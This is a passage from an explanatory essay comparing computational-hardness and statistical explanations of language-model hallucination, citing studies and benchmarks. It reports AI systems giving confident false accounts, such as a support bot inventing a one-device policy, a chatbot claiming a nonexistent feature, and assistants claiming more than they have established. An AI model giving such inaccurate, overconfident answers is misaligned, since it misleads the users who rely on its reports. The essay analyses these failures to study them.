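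The theorem guarantees that some problems need the extra time, but not that any particular practical task is one of them. Two of Sikka and Sikka's examples don't fit their argument. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications. But a prompt containing both matrices has a length $N$ of at least $2n^2$ tokens, so $N^2$ is at least $4n^4$, and the model performs more operations than the task requires. The model may still get the product wrong, but a shortage of operations wouldn't be the cause.

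Their other example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which they say means comparing it with about $10^{17}$ other routes. But a method from 1962 finds the shortest route by building it up from the best partial routes. This takes roughly 400 million steps, far fewer than the small Llama model performs in reading 17 tokens.

### Reasoning, tools and checkers

A better-founded limit on a single pass is the number of steps a model can perform one after another, which is fixed by its number of layers, however long the input is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that transformers answering in one pass, with realistic precision, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, built from "and", "or", "not" and majority-vote gates. Most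 theorists believe that P contains problems outside this class, but no one has proved it.

Models that reason before answering can use more than one pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by generating t intermediate tokens. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the earlier moves to locate the head, then looks for the last token that wrote a symbol there. With polynomially many tokens, such transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, and with no limit on tokens they can carry out any computation. The proofs show that suitable weights exist but leave open whether training finds them.

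Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning helps, first because each token still comes from the same limited operation. But a long computation can consist of many small steps, as the simulation result shows. Their second reason is that models have far fewer tokens than many tasks require, which is sometimes true. For example, the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks, so a model limited to 100,000 tokens can't list them all.

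A model that can't solve a problem directly could write a short program that does. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models on puzzles that require rearranging a list into a target order. An ordinary search program solves these in under a tenth of a second. Without tools, GPT-4o was right 78% of the time when the shortest solution had 10 moves, 34% when it had 30, and less than 10% beyond 50. Across the twelve models, accuracy was 17% to 42% without tools and 76% to 94% with them. Further training on solutions of the ideal length added less than three percentage points, which Guo, Wu and Yiu take as evidence of a limit in the architecture. They may be right, but it's a limit on keeping track of a list without a tool, since the puzzles are easy for a computer.

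Companies also put checks around a model, and Futurism's *Double Agent* reports that AI leaders expect these guardrails to filter out hallucinations. Sikka and Sikka argue that one model-based agent generally can't verify another's work on a hard task, because verifying would take at least as long as the task. Matrix multiplication is again a counterexample. To check that C is the product of A and B, a program can pick a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so the chance of missing the error in 20 repetitions is less than one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the 20 repetitions take about 60 million multiplications, while computing the product by the standard method takes a billion.

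They have a stronger case with shortest routes. A program can quickly check that a route is under 500 miles, but nobody knows a fast general method for checking that no shorter route exists. They also accept that several models working together can do more than a single model can.

The part of their argument that holds is a limit on total computation. If the number of operations a system performs for a request, including those for every token, tool call and helper agent, can't exceed some fixed polynomial in the request's length, then there are tasks it can't always complete correctly. The same is true of any computer, and a system that runs out of time can still abstain.

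### Accuracy as problems get harder

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Complexity*, tested whether a problem's worst-case complexity predicts how many tokens models use on it. They gave five models twelve standard problems, with lists of 10 to 100 items and no tools. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.01 to 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. With lists of 80 items, one model needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy at sorting than at subset sum. Sorting takes about $n \log n$ steps, while subset sum, which asks whether some of the numbers add up to a given total, is NP-hard.

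Wu and colleagues suggest that sorting requires a long output that any mistake can make wrong, whereas a model can often solve subset sum by trying a few likely candidates. Their subset sum instances may also have been easy. The experiment therefore shows that a problem's complexity class does not reliably predict how difficult a model will find it, but it does not rule out that hard instances cause failures.

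Length alone can produce what looks like a sudden collapse. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in a model's attention accumulate until they cross a threshold and the model outputs a wrong token. If there are two independent directions in which the errors can go, their formula for accuracy on a task of length c becomes

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

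where r measures the noise. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400, although r never changes.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on three models from 2025, using eight tasks and 200,000 prompts, and it fitted well in most cases. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the models a rule that determines each move, so the models didn't have to find the solution themselves. Accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves grew. Sikka and Sikka cite a similar collapse, reported by researchers at Apple, as support for their view. Raju and Netrapalli also reworded a multiplication task so that every digit was labelled with its place. With this prompt, the weaker Gemini model was more accurate than the stronger one was with an ordinary prompt, even though the multiplication was no easier.

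Some failures persist as models grow. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of algebra problems, reports that seven models all answered every problem correctly with 2 to 12 branches, but that accuracy fell sharply between 15 and 25. A model with 8 billion parameters failed at the same point as one with 235 billion. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes sharp drops despite large token budgets. These results match one part of the pattern expected from hardness, but an algebra problem with 25 branches isn't difficult for an ordinary program.

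On other tests, the difficulty at which performance collapses depends on the model. In *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), which used satisfiability problems of increasing difficulty, one model with 14 billion parameters stayed above 90% throughout, while another with 13 billion fell below 30% at the harder levels. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below 40% on the longest logic problems, while the newer Gemini 3.1 remained nearly perfect. Worst-case hardness results apply to every fast algorithm, so they can't explain a failure that disappears with the next model.

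Newer models still fail more often on complicated cases. *MechReasoner* (2026) tests models on predicting how physical mechanisms will behave. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 20 to 75 percentage points lower on the most complex quarter of the complexity scale than on the simplest quarter, depending on the type of question. Answers marked wrong often had many correct parts, which suggests that the failures came more from accumulated small errors than from an inability to do the task.

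### Missing facts and rewarded guesses

Many errors involve no difficult computation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by the computer scientist Adam Kalai and three colleagues, reports that three popular chatbots gave three different wrong answers when asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation. No amount of reasoning could have produced the right title. The paper explains such errors statistically.

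Their analysis starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate the distribution of a large body of text. The result is called a base model. They compare generating statements with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Half the test statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. The base model serves as the judge: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

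$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is its error rate as a judge ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it judges valid and their total probability in the training distribution.

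Suppose a text consists of the birthdays of 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 false ones. By chance, the training sample includes only 800 people. One model imitates the whole distribution and picks a random date for each of the other 200. Another mentions only the 800 birthdays it has learned.

| | Guesses the missing birthdays | Mentions only known birthdays |
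|---|---|---|
| $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ | 20% | 20% |
| $\lvert V\rvert/\lvert E\rvert$ | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| δ | 0 | 20% |
| Lower bound on errors | 19.73% | None |
| Actual errors | 19.95% | 0 |

Neither model can recognize the 200 missing birthdays as valid. The model that guesses is perfectly calibrated and wrong a fifth of the time. The other makes no errors but omits those 200 people, whom the text mentions as often as the rest. Pretraining penalizes that omission, which pushes base models toward guessing.

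Developers can estimate the share of facts missing from the training data without knowing what those facts are. They can use a method of Alan Turing's, which puts the chance that the next fact drawn will be new at roughly the share of facts seen exactly once so far. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The inequality doesn't make errors unavoidable in a finished assistant. Kalai and his colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". A program could answer the questions it can look up in a database or work out with a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Later training could teach a model to abstain, but they argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".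 On such a test, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds t. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and a model that is 80% confident has an expected score of −1 if it answers. With t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and the same model's expected score is 0.6.

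This part of the explanation is plausible, but it rests on an argument about incentives and a survey of benchmarks, not on an experiment that changed the grading. Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier version of the mathematical part in 2024. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version treated a fact as a statement that belongs to the distribution of documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it said something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if it was true. The 2025 version instead allows any division of statements into valid ones and errors.

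### How much each account explains

The statistical account includes hardness as a special case. Suppose the prompts ask a model to decrypt messages without the key, and the training text contains the correct decryptions. If the encryption is secure, the model can't distinguish right decryptions from wrong ones, just as it can't distinguish a stranger's birthday from the other 364 dates. The inequality then implies that a calibrated base model will nearly always answer these prompts incorrectly. Kalai and his colleagues list computational hardness as one cause of errors, alongside missing facts, models poorly suited to a task, unfamiliar questions and mistakes in the training data.

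"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses letter counting as an example of a task to which a model can be badly suited. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word as a few chunks rather than separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and found one D. Counting letters is easy for a computer, and a few hundred extra tokens were enough to correct the error.

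Well-known failures in products also seem to come more from missing facts than from hard problems. In April 2025, a customer of the programming tool Cursor asked why it logged him out whenever he switched laptops, and the support bot cited a one-device policy that didn't exist (freeCodeCamp, *That's Embarrassing*). ChatGPT told people that the music service Soundslice could import guitar notation typed as plain text. It couldn't, but so many people tried that the company added the feature (Willison, 2025). Looking up the answer would have prevented both errors.

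Errors of this kind persist. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reported in May that AI tools may be hallucinating less but still give false answers in confident language. Futurism says that hardly any popular chatbot abstains when it is unsure. Other common errors are caused by neither a missing fact nor a hard computation. In Humanity's First Exam, for instance, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

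Mohsin and colleagues attribute hallucination to "intrinsic computational and statistical limits", but the evidence for the statistical limits is much better than for the computational ones. Even Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their inevitability theorem doesn't explain errors on problems within a model's computational abilities, and most of the failures described here are of that kind. Missing facts and rewarded guessing seem to best explain invented policies, features and titles, while accumulated slips seem to best explain collapses on long but easy tasks. Worst-case hardness probably explains only a small share of the failures people notice.

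Hardness may explain more of the failures that users don't notice than of those they do. If an assistant says Soundslice has a feature it lacks, anyone can find out. But if an assistant plans a delivery route through 200 addresses and calls it the shortest, and the route is 2% longer than necessary, the driver will still arrive on time and nobody will report an error. Collections of known failures therefore undercount mistakes on hard problems. To estimate how common these mistakes are, researchers would have to test assistants on hard problems with known answers and record how often the assistants claim more than they have established.
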